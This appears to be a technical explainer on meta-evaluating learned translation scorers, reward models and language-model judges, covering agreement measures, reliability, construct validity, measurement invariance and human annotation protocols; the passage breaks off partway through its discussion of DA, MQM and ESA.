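# Do learned evaluators of AI outputs stay valid when the annotation protocol or the domain changes?

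## What a learned scorer is and how its agreement with people is measured

A learned scorer is a model that grades the output of other models. Its developers collect human ratings of outputs such as translations, summaries or chatbot replies, and train the model to reproduce those ratings. It can then grade new outputs without a person reading them. Companies use such scorers to choose between two versions of a translation system. Developers of language models use them to select the best of several candidate answers, or to provide the reward signal in training.

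The ratings behind a scorer come from particular people following specific instructions on one kind of text. Suppose a team's scorer agreed well with its raters last year, when they gave news texts one overall grade each. This year the texts are medical, and the raters mark individual errors instead. Whether the team can keep its scorer depends on what the developers fitted it to and how agreement was measured.

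### How developers build a scorer

Machine translation has the longest record of testing scorers against people's judgments, because the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings of translation systems and has tested scorers against them since 2007. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that many later translation scorers follow. A COMET regressor takes the source sentence, the machine's output, and a reference translation written by a person. An encoder (a language model pretrained on text in many languages) turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector at each of its layers. A pooling step merges the layers with learned weights and averages over the tokens, which leaves one vector each for the source (s), the output (h) and the reference (r). The model then joins h, r, the element-by-element products h⊙s and h⊙r, and the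 absolute differences |h − s| and |h − r| into one long vector, which a small feed-forward network maps to a single number.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error between that number and the human score y, over n rated outputs:

L = (1/n) Σ (f(sᵢ, hᵢ, rᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The human score is the only term in this formula that reflects quality, so Rei and colleagues could train the same architecture on different labels. They trained one regressor to predict how much a person had to edit each translation to correct it (173,000 examples), and another to predict scores derived from experts' error annotations (12,000 examples). They also trained a variant with a different loss on pairs of translations in which raters had scored one above the other.

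Developers of chatbots mostly collect comparisons of this pairwise kind. A person reads two replies to the same prompt x and picks the better one, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻. A reward model r assigns a number to each reply, and developers typically train it with a Bradley-Terry loss, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between two rewards into the probability that a person picks the first reply:

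P(y⁺ over y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Since only the gap matters, adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. COMET regressors differ because they learn the scale of their labels, while a reward model is trained only on raters' choices.

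A language-model judge can work without either kind of training. The developer writes a prompt that contains the grading instructions and the text, and the model returns a grade. For example, *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, uses a single prompt to obtain a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation from open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. The developer only has to edit the prompt to give the judge new instructions, but its grades may not match those of people following the same instructions.

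Most translation scorers can be classified by whether they need a reference translation and whether their developers trained them on human quality ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 48 scorers, and the table groups some of them by these properties.

| | Human quality ratings used in training | No human quality ratings used in training |
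|---|---|---|
| Reference needed | COMET-22, MetricX-25-Ref | BLEU, chrF, BERTScore |
| No reference needed | COMETKiwi-22, MetricX-25-QE | UvA-MT, GPT-4.1 with a grading prompt |

BLEU counts the short word sequences the output shares with the reference, and chrF does the same with sequences of characters. BERTScore compares the two texts using word vectors from a pretrained model, so synonyms can receive credit. COMETKiwi resembles COMET but uses only the source and the output. MetricX-25 is a regressor built on a language model with 12 billion parameters, and its developers submitted versions with and without a reference. UvA-MT scores a translation by the average likelihood a language model assigns to its tokens, on the assumption that good translations are probable.

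The right-hand column is less clear-cut than it looks. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that makers of closed language models do not publish their training procedures, so outsiders cannot know what data went into a prompted judge, and that data may include past human ratings. There are also practical reasons to drop the reference. References are expensive, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) notes that for a task such as dialogue, even creating them is not simple.

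### Measuring agreement

Meta-evaluation means testing a scorer against human judgement. The usual data set contains several systems' translations of the same segments (sentences or paragraphs), with a human score and a scorer's score for each translation. Segment-level agreement measures whether the scorer ranks individual outputs in the same order as the raters. System-level agreement measures whether it ranks the systems in the same order, usually after averaging each system's segment scores. A company choosing between systems needs system-level agreement. Segment-level agreement is needed for picking the best of several candidate translations or rewarding single replies in training.

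The simplest measures count the pairs of items that the scorer and the raters order the same way (C, for concordant) and the pairs they order in opposite ways (D, for discordant). Without ties, Kendall's tau is (C − D)/(C + D), which runs from −1 to 1, and pairwise accuracy is C/(C + D), the share of pairs that the scorer orders as the raters do. The two are equivalent, since tau equals twice the accuracy minus one. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which draws on 2.3 million human judgements of 4,380 systems, argues for pairwise accuracy at the system level because people mostly use scorers to compare two systems. Reward-model benchmarks report the same measure, computed over pairs of replies. No scorer can reach a perfect value on average, because the human ranking is itself noisy, so *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*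 (2021) recommends publishing an upper bound with the results.

Pairwise accuracy gives a hair's-breadth difference the same weight as a large one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) to correct this. For each pair of systems they run a permutation test. The test swaps the two systems' labels at random, segment by segment, recomputes the difference between the averages, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the data cannot separate them. One p-value comes from the human scores and one from the scorer's, and SPA is the average over all pairs of

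1 − |p(human) − p(scorer)|

In an invented example with three systems, raters find A and B almost equal and C clearly worse.

| | p, A against B | p, A against C | p, B against C | Kendall's tau | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | | | |
| Scorer X | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Scorer Y | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
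| Scorer Z | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

X and Y both place B above A, while the raters place A above B, so they have the same pairwise accuracy. But the raters could barely tell A from B. Under SPA, X loses 0.2 on that pair for its small gap in favour of B, and Y loses 0.58 for its decisive gap. Z has every pair in the right order but still ranks last under SPA, because its scores hardly separate C from the others.

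SPA also distinguishes scorers more finely than pairwise accuracy does. In one English-to-German test with 14 systems, Thompson and colleagues found that 21 scorers had only 11 distinct pairwise accuracy values, with five scorers tied at one of them, while every scorer had a different SPA value. WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level measure in 2024.

Ties matter more at the segment level. When experts count errors, many translations have none and receive the same score. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that 53% of the English-to-German pairs in the 2022 WMT data had tied human scores, and that in 40% of all pairs both translations were free of errors. Existing versions of Kendall's tau gave no credit for recognizing a tie. In one example from the paper, the human scores for six translations are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2). One scorer returns (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1) and gets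 one of the 15 pairs wrong, while another returns (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and misses all six ties. The version of tau that WMT used at the time gives these scorers 0.78 and 0.77. The paper instead counts a pair as correct if the scorer and the humans put it in the same order or both score it as a tie, which gives 0.93 and 0.60.

That rule alone would disadvantage regressors, because their decimal scores are almost never equal. COMET-22 tied 1.3% of the English-to-German pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, a judge made by prompting GPT-4, tied 69.6%. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration, which counts every score difference smaller than a threshold ε as a tie and chooses the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the test set.

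For one sentence, the raters give systems A, B and C from the earlier example scores of 0, 0 and −5 (zero means no errors), and the scorer gives them 0.86, 0.84 and 0.60. For another sentence, the raters give −1, 0 and −5, and the scorer gives 0.81, 0.84 and 0.55. With no threshold for ties, the scorer gets five of the six pairs right and misses the raters' tie between A and B on the first sentence. A threshold of 0.025 makes 0.86 and 0.84 a tie but keeps 0.84 and 0.81 apart, so all six pairs are right. A threshold of 0.05 makes both pairs ties, so only five are right. Systems are compared only within a sentence, so a scorer gains nothing by detecting that some sentences are harder to translate than others.

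The more pairs the human raters tie, the higher an uninformative scorer can score on this measure. On the 2022 English-to-German data, a scorer that declares every pair tied reaches 0.534, and the best scorer reached only 0.605. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues included a control scorer that takes only the source sentence as input. It gives all translations of a sentence the same score, so its accuracy should be close to the share of pairs that the raters tied. Its accuracy was 0.193. A segment accuracy of 0.5 would therefore be worse than declaring every pair tied on the 2022 data, but well above the control scorer on the 2025 data.

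### Good at one level, poor at the other

The 2025 WMT results, averaged over the 14 language pairs with references, show how much the two levels can differ. YiSi-1 in the table is related to BERTScore.

| Scorer | System level (SPA) | Segment level (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
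| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Source-only control | 0.509 | 0.193 |

Claude 4 was among the best scorers for ranking systems but among the weaker ones for ranking single translations. Averaging can produce such a gap because errors that affect all systems alike cancel out over hundreds of segments, even when each grade is unreliable. The opposite gap appears when a scorer orders most single outputs well but consistently overrates one system, since averaging preserves that bias. Ties may also contribute to Claude 4's gap, because tie calibration can merge close scores but cannot separate two outputs that a judge gave the same round number. Lavie and colleagues did not settle on an explanation and asked for further analysis. For the team with last year's scorer, a good record in choosing systems is therefore weak evidence that the scorer can pick the best translation of a given sentence.

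### Four things that can change

Any of four changes could cause a scorer's measured agreement with people to fall from one year to the next, and published comparisons often don't separate them.

**The annotation protocol** comprises the instructions, the scale, the pool of raters and the rule that combines their ratings. Under Direct Assessment (DA), a rater gives each translation one grade from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark errors and a formula computes the score. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark errors and then set a grade themselves. The protocol shapes both the labels a scorer learns from and the labels that test it. For example, COMET-22 learned from DA grades, while most of the 2025 WMT test used ESA. Isolating the protocol's effect requires holding the texts fixed, but the two COMET regressors of 2020 were trained on different texts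 as well as different labels. One was fitted to editing effort on information technology and life-science text, and the other to error annotations on customer-support chat. They reached a tau of 0.539 and 0.615, respectively, on English to Russian, but this comparison can't show whether the labels or the texts made the difference.

**The domain or language** of the text can change while the raters' instructions stay the same. Comparing raw correlations across domains is unsafe because, as Zouhar and colleagues explain, the number and quality of the translations in each test set also affect the correlation. They instead measure how far a scorer's correlation exceeds that of simple overlap measures such as BLEU and chrF within each domain. They acknowledge that this assumes overlap measures work equally well in every domain, which they cannot prove.

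A scorer's measured agreement with people depends on **the systems being graded**, even when the raters and texts stay the same. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that a few outlier translation systems can make a scorer look much better than it is, because almost any scorer can recognize a very bad system. Newer systems pose another problem because some developers tune them against the scorers that later grade them. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way, the SPA of COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840. Reward models face the same issue. Razin and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when the benchmark's replies differ from those produced by the language model being trained.

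A change in **the agreement measure** is the only change a team can rule out without new ratings, by recomputing the old result with the new formula. The effect can be large. On the 2022 English-to-German data, with the same translations and human scores, Deutsch and colleagues found that GEMBA-GPT-4 ranked first under one version of Kendall's tau, fifteenth under an older version that counts every tie by the scorer as an error, and sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy. It ranked first partly because tau is undefined when all scores for a sentence are equal, and the usual procedure dropped such sentences from the average, so scorers with many ties were evaluated on fewer sentences. Some other substitutions have little effect. When Lavie and colleagues replaced SPA with plain pairwise accuracy in the 2025 results, no scorer's value changed by more than 0.033.

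## What it means for a scorer to be valid

Agreement with raters is evidence that a scorer works, and measurement theory helps us judge how strong that evidence is. Psychologists and educational researchers developed the theory for tests of people, such as language exams. Random error changes from one sitting to the next and averages out over many sittings, and a test with little of it is reliable. Systematic error pushes results in the same direction every time, as when a language exam rewards knowledge of a specialist subject. A test is valid to the extent that its scores reflect the construct, which is the ability or quality the examiner wants to measure. Nobody can directly observe a construct such as language ability, translation quality or helpfulness.

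### Reliability

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied this theory to scorers of generated text. In its classical form, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and reliability is the share of the variance in X that comes from T:

X = T + E

reliability = var(T) / var(X) = 1 − var(E) / var(X)

An output's true score is the average that the same grading procedure would give over endless repetitions. Reliability is the share of the variance in grades that is not due to random error. If grades vary across translations with a variance of 100, and random error accounts for 36 of that, the reliability is 0.64. Since nobody observes the true score, researchers can estimate reliability by grading the same outputs twice and correlating the two sets of grades. A COMET regressor returns the same score each time, so its reliability on this test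 is 1. Prompted judges often sample their answers at random, and Xiao and colleagues found that some of them fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability.

The word "true" is misleading here, because T includes every mistake that the procedure makes consistently. A scorer that only counted words would be perfectly reliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a similar case, in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was tested on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The model picked the better answer in 46.3% of cases, which is worse than chance, and the majority of five votes was right in 48.2%. Voting helped so little because repetition removes only random error, and the model kept making the same mistakes. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was above 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges.

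### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

A team can use the same translation scorer to choose between two systems, to decide which medical leaflets need a human check, or to reward a model in training. The first use assumes that a difference between the systems' average scores reflects a difference in quality. The second assumes that a score of 0.8 indicates the same quality in a leaflet as in the texts on which the team set its threshold. The third assumes that scores still track quality once the model learns to raise them. Support for one assumption may provide little evidence for the others.

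For this reason Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that researchers validate interpretations and uses of scores, and not the test itself. Xiao and colleagues take the same position from the psychologist Samuel Messick. Kane's method is to write out the argument that leads from the test responses to the final claim, with every inference and assumption, and then to examine how plausible each step is. For the team with last year's scorer, the argument might run as follows:

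1. The raters' grades reflect translation quality.
2. The scorer reproduces those grades on news texts.
3. It would also reproduce them on medical texts.
4. The system with the higher average score will serve the team's users better.

Moving from news to medical texts casts doubt on the third step but not the first two. A new annotation protocol means the first step must be justified again, because the new grades may reflect a different idea of quality.

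Some theorists disagree with Kane and Messick and treat validity as a property of the instrument, an approach described in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013). The dispute makes little practical difference here, because even someone who considers a scorer valid in itself needs new evidence before relying on it for texts, raters or systems that earlier tests did not include.

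### The components of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought the vocabulary of construct validity into machine learning. It lists seven components of construct validity, and the last column of the table applies each one to a translation scorer.

| Component | Requirement | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The scores look plausible. | Do garbled translations receive low scores? |
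| Content validity | The measure captures the whole construct. | Do scores fall for omissions and wrong terms as well as for clumsy phrasing? |
| Convergent validity | Scores correlate with other measures of the same construct. | Do scores agree with experts' ratings? |
| Discriminant validity | Scores do not track other constructs. | Do equally good translations score the same whatever their length? |
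| Predictive validity | Scores predict related outcomes outside the measure. | Do editors need less time to correct high-scoring translations? |
| Hypothesis validity | Scores support what researchers already know about the construct. | Do experienced translators outscore beginners? |
| Consequential validity | The consequences of using the scores are acceptable. | Do speakers of some languages get worse service because of the scores? |

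Jacobs and Wallach treat face validity as a precondition, since scores that look absurd are unlikely to pass any other check. Content validity is harder to establish because it depends on a definition of the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how papers on language-model judges handled "fluency" in SummEval, a common summarization benchmark. The human experts had compared several summaries and rated each from 1 to 5 for the grammar and writing of its individual sentences. One paper gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked for a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. The papers all compared their judges' answers with the same human ratings.

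Most tests of scorers correlate scores with human ratings, which addresses only convergent validity. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this proves little if the ratings are doubtful, and point to vague instructions and undefined criteria in much of the earlier human evaluation. Predictive validity requires an outcome that the ratings don't already contain. For a reward model, that could be the quality of the language model trained with it. Unlike the other components, consequential validity concerns the effects of measuring, and *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, includes both intended and unintended effects.

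### Noisy labels lower the correlation

Random errors in human labels make every scorer look worse than it is. Suppose that the errors in the labels and in the scorer are independent of each other and of the true scores. They then increase the variance of both sets of scores without adding to the covariance between them. Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviations gives the attenuation formula:

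observed correlation = true correlation × √(scorer reliability × label reliability)

A perfectly reliable scorer whose true correlation with the labels is 0.8 will have an observed correlation of 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.40 if the labels have a reliability of 0.25. If a new protocol raises label reliability to 0.64, the observed correlation becomes 0.8 × √0.64 = 0.64, although the scorer hasn't changed. A worse scorer, with a true correlation of 0.6, would reach 0.48 under the new protocol and appear better than the first scorer, which reached 0.40 under the old one. Comparing both scorers on the same labels avoids this mistake, because label noise then shrinks both correlations by the same factor.

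The number of raters per output has the same effect. If the raters' errors are independent, the average of k ratings has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating. Six ratings with a reliability of 0.25 each have a combined reliability of 0.67, which raises the observed correlation of the first scorer from 0.40 to 0.65. A protocol that collects more ratings per output can therefore produce higher correlations even if each rater works as before.

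The formula also explains how a scorer can agree with a rater better than a second rater does. Two raters who share the same true score and each have a reliability of 0.25 correlate at only 0.25, because both ratings contain noise. The first scorer correlates at 0.40 with either of them, even though it tracks their shared true score imperfectly. Yang and colleagues report a similar result on 200 technical answers, where the best judge had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.620 with the human labels, compared with 0.562 for the human raters. This result does not establish that the judge assesses answers better than a person does.

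Dividing a scorer's observed correlation with raters' labels by the square root of the labels' reliability estimates its correlation with the true score, meaning the labels that the same protocol would produce without noise. If raters under a new protocol penalize errors that the old raters ignored, the true score changes too. The correction also fails if the scorer and the raters share a bias, such as overrating long answers, because the shared bias raises the observed correlation.

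### Reliability figures that describe the test set

The attenuation formula requires an estimate of reliability, which depends on the outputs in the test. Suppose random error has a variance of 75. If the true scores have a variance of 25, the reliability is 0.25. If the team adds much better and much worse outputs and the variance of the true scores rises to 133, the reliability is 0.64, even though the raters and instructions are the same.

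This dependence causes trouble when researchers apply classical statistics to language-model judges, as Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates. Zhu built short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might contain. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided for each claim whether the answer contained it, and because Zhu had built the answers, the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, Zhu computed the Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a common measure of how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it:

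KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here K is the number of checklist items, pⱼ is the share of answers that pass item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge, so KR-20 does not measure the judge's reliability. The judge was wrong on only 4.72% of items, yet KR-20 on its verdicts was 0.5223, which would be poor for a measure of reliability. A judge that made no errors would have scored 0.5231. In simulations at the same 4.72% error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in the number of claims they contained.

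Zhu found related problems with two statistics that readers can mistake for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Even when every verdict was correct, the dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 at various pass marks, and Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85. Both treat the checklist as a sample from a larger set of possible claims, so they count variation in which claims were sampled as error. That is useful to an exam board that wants to know whether a candidate would pass a different set of questions, but a team needs correct labels to measure how often its judge is right. Using such labels, Zhu found that the judge accepted 10.4% of missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of present ones. The experiment covers one judge and artificial answers, but the problem with KR-20 would arise with any judge because it follows from the formula.

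### The same quality should receive the same score

Reliability and correlation can both look good within two groups of outputs even if the scores mean different things in each. Measurement invariance is the condition that rules this out. If Q is the true quality of an output, X its score and g its group, the condition is that the distribution of scores at a given quality is the same in every group:

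P(X | Q, g) = P(X | Q)

The groups can be domains, languages, annotation protocols or the systems that produced the outputs. Suppose a scorer gives two news translations, of quality 60 and 80, scores of 0.70 and 0.80, but gives two medical translations of the same qualities scores of 0.50 and 0.60. It ranks the translations correctly within each domain. But it scores the worse news translation above the better medical one, and a rule that sends everything below 0.65 to a human would send only the two medical translations.

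Ranking single outputs within one domain does not require invariance across domains, only that better outputs in that domain get higher scores, apart from random error. The medical penalty in the example therefore does no harm here. Comparing systems by their average scores requires more, because averages depend on the size of the gaps between outputs as well as their order. For example, if a scorer treats any quality above 70 as 70, a system A with translations of quality 50 and 100 has a higher average quality than a system B with two of quality 70 (75 against 70), but a lower average score (60 against 70). This problem does not arise if scores rise linearly with quality.

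In either case, the relation between score and quality must be the same for all the systems being compared. A scorer that adds 0.05 to the score of every medical translation leaves the ranking intact, but one that adds 0.05 only to system A's scores can reverse it. Ranking systems within a domain therefore requires invariance across systems, but not across domains. Correlation with raters within each group can't reveal a shift between groups, because adding a constant to all the scores in a group doesn't change the correlation within that group.

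### Separating one quality from another

Xiao and colleagues turned these ideas into MetricEval, a set of statistical checks. They tested 16 automatic scorers on SummEval, which contains 1,700 summaries by 17 models. Three experts had rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. To check whether the experts had measured four separate traits, the researchers used a multitrait-multimethod table, which lists the correlations between several traits measured by several methods. Here each expert counts as a method. Different experts' ratings of the same trait should correlate strongly, and much more than one expert's ratings of different traits.

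| Ratings compared | Correlations (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|
| Coherence, different experts | 0.79, 0.69, 0.81 |
| Relevance, different experts | 0.79, 0.78, 0.72 |
| Coherence and relevance, same expert | 0.71, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Coherence and consistency, same expert | 0.35, 0.41, 0.09 |

The experts distinguished coherence from consistency but hardly from relevance. A factor analysis, which explains many correlated ratings by a small number of hidden causes, supported a four-factor model, but the coherence and relevance factors were closely related.

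G-Eval, a prompted judge, had the same problem to a greater degree. Its GPT-4 coherence score correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings. It also correlated more strongly with the fluency ratings than G-Eval's fluency score did (0.60). The data cover only 17 models, so small differences between these correlations may be due to chance. But comparing each G-Eval score only with the matching human rating would have shown respectable convergent validity without revealing the overlap.

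Xiao and colleagues warn that scorers trained or tested on such ratings can inherit the confusion. A scorer that learned "coherence" from them might do well on news, where coherent summaries also tend to be relevant, and fail on texts where summaries often have one quality without the other. The correlations alone can't establish whether the experts failed to separate the two qualities or the better summaries really had more of both. Distinguishing these explanations requires outputs that differ in only one of the two qualities.

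### Changing only what should matter

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) builds a test from such outputs and measures two properties of a judge. Invariance (S) is the share of irrelevant edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same, and sensitivity (R) is the share of relevant edits after which it changes. A valid judge needs both to be high. A judge that always returns the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so invariance alone is not evidence of validity. Requiring both makes the test stricter than the many studies that only examine whether judges react to length, formatting or the order of answers.

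The judges had to assess whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older patients." Replacing "older patients" with "all patients" widens the claim, and replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" strengthens it. Either edit should change the verdict, but changing the word order should not. One model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them. Three human annotators then decided whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed, and the researchers kept only the edits for which the majority's judgment matched the intended one.

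Seven judges, each from a different developer, graded the sentences on a numerical scale. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts with their own cut-offs, so that they could compare the judges when each kept its verdict after at least 90% of irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of relevant ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits, and the weakest, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%. All seven changed their verdict more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim stronger (38.3% against 26.2% on average). Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict in just 21% of cases.

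The invariance figure makes the judges look somewhat better than they are, because it covers only changes of format, style and word order. It excludes two types of edit that made sentences longer, because the annotators disagreed about whether the extra words changed the claim. The sensitivity figure may be too low, because a judge's grade can move in response to a change without moving far enough to cross the cut-off. The test also covers only one construct and mostly small or inexpensive judges, so larger judges or other constructs could give different results. Even so, the gap between 0.945 and 0.319 is far too large for a few mislabelled edits to explain.

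Common benchmarks had not revealed this weakness, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks' labels are part of the reason. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting to predict which of two answers was labeled as better. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Label set | Labels reproduced from surface features |
|---|---|
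| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |

On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of pairs. On MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with two thirds of the votes has done no better than a predictor that ignores what the answers say. Higher agreement is better evidence of validity, but how much better is uncertain. The predictor was fitted to each label set separately and did much worse when applied to another, so a judge that never trained on a benchmark's labels may not be able to exploit the same cues.

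### A capable judge with the wrong question

A judge can also follow its instructions well and still measure the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes such a case. Rodrigues had three language-model agents plan a trip together and gave one of them a wrong destination. A judge compared each agent's output with six facts and flagged each fact that the output contradicted. When every agent could read the others' full outputs, the average share of flagged facts rose from 0.289 to 0.554. Rodrigues first took this to mean that the wrong destination had spread from agent to agent.

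But an agent that can read its teammates' outputs can also report their mistakes. A planner might write that the booking agent lists Lisbon although the task says Barcelona. The judge's instructions required it to flag that sentence because it mentions a wrong destination, even though the planner had the destination right. Rodrigues then had three judges from different vendors relabel the saved outputs, distinguishing wrong values that an agent asserted from wrong values that it attributed to someone else.

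Sharing outputs raised the rate of wrong values by 0.1996 when Rodrigues counted every mention, but changed it by −0.0208 (95% interval −0.0458 to 0.0041) when he counted only assertions. The judges found that teammates who had seen the wrong destination attributed it to someone else in 49 of 50 outputs, and Rodrigues withdrew the original claim.

This is a failure of measurement invariance between the two conditions. Agents in one condition made no more errors of their own than agents in the other, but the judge gave them worse scores because they could see and discuss the errors of others. More trials would not have corrected this, since the judge made the same mistake each time.

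The corrected result is less certain than the diagnosis. The new labels also come from language models, and no person has checked them yet. In a later run with 40 trials per condition, sharing outputs lowered the rate of assertions by 0.0505 when two judges had to agree on each label, and raised it by 0.0161 when either judge was enough. Mentions increased under both rules. The agents also had instructions to point out conflicts, so other teams of agents may report each other's errors less often.

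### Is agreement with people enough?

Many developers would consider most of this unnecessary. They could argue that translation quality and helpfulness are defined only by human judgement, so a scorer need only predict people's ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues found this assumption in widely cited papers on language-model judges, one of which describes GPT-4 as a "surrogate for humans".

The argument is correct for some uses. If a company wants to predict which of two replies its customers will choose, the customers' choices are the construct. If those customers prefer long replies, length is a legitimate cue, and a scorer that uses it is valid for that purpose. This may partly explain the MT-Bench result, since Chen and colleagues could not determine whether the voters had judged quality or had largely preferred a certain length. But if the company wants to know which reply is more accurate,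 its customers' choices are a poor standard, and agreeing with them more closely could make the scorer worse.

In the agent experiment, people who followed the first judge's instructions would also have flagged the planner's sentence about Lisbon, so high agreement with them would have shown only that they shared the judge's error. Rodrigues measured how much the choice of question mattered by comparing the original judge's flags with the new labels. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.708 when the new labels counted every mention of a wrong value, but 0.355 to 0.414 for individual new judges when their labels counted assertions alone.

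Neither case is a reason to abandon human judgement as the standard. Chen and colleagues relied on people to decide which edits should change a verdict, so the judges in their experiment failed by disagreeing with people. Ordinary benchmarks missed that disagreement because the answers in each pair differ in many ways at once, so a judge can pick the preferred answer for the wrong reason. The argument for testing a scorer by its agreement with people therefore holds if people answer the question that matters for the scorer's use, and if the test includes outputs where judging for the wrong reason gives the wrong answer.

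A scorer that measures only length illustrates the second condition. Suppose the better translation was the longer one in 80% of last year's pairs, because the weaker systems tended to leave out words. The scorer therefore agreed with the raters on 80% of pairs. This year the systems no longer leave anything out, and the better translation is the longer one in half of the pairs. Agreement falls to 50%, although the scorer, the raters and their instructions haven't changed. The team could have discovered the problem last year by checking the scorer on pairs of equal length.

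## How the annotation protocol changes the human scores

The team's scorer can lose agreement with people without getting worse if last year's overall grades and this year's error marks would rank the same translations differently. Four choices in the annotation protocol can affect the ranking: who rates, what the raters see, what scale they use, and how their judgements are converted into a number. The same choices arise when people rate summaries or chatbot replies.

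Raters range from anonymous crowd workers to professional translators. They may see a single sentence or the whole document, and they may compare a translation with the source text or with a reference. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) examines who the raters are, how much context they see and how the references are made, because these can affect whether a machine appears to translate as well as a person. For example, a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice when a translation changes a person's name from one sentence to the next.

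The last choice, how to turn judgements into a number, can change how systems rank even when the ratings stay the same. The WMT 2020 organizers published two averages for each system, one of raw grades and one of z-scores. A z-score is the raw grade minus the rater's average, divided by the rater's standard deviation, which makes strict and lenient raters comparable. In the Chinese-to-English results listed in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), DeepMind's system ranked first on raw grades but sixth on z-scores, while VolcTrans went from fifth to first. The systems were close in quality, and raters had graded different documents for different systems, so correcting for a strict rater helped some systems more than others.

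### DA, MQM and ESA

WMT made Direct Assessment (DA) its official method for ranking systems in 2017. Raters give a single grade from 0 to 100, and WMT added descriptions of the quality levels in 2022. DA is fast and doesn't require specialists, but raters use the scale in different ways, so a reliable average needs many ratings.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts label each error with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. The basic formula for the score is:

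MQM score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors)

Many papers omit the minus sign and report error points, so lower is better. In the version by Freitag and colleagues, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 points and a translation too garbled to annotate scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced separating the systems with keeping their ranking stable when the data was resampled. They did not measure whether a major error harms readers five times as much as a minor one.

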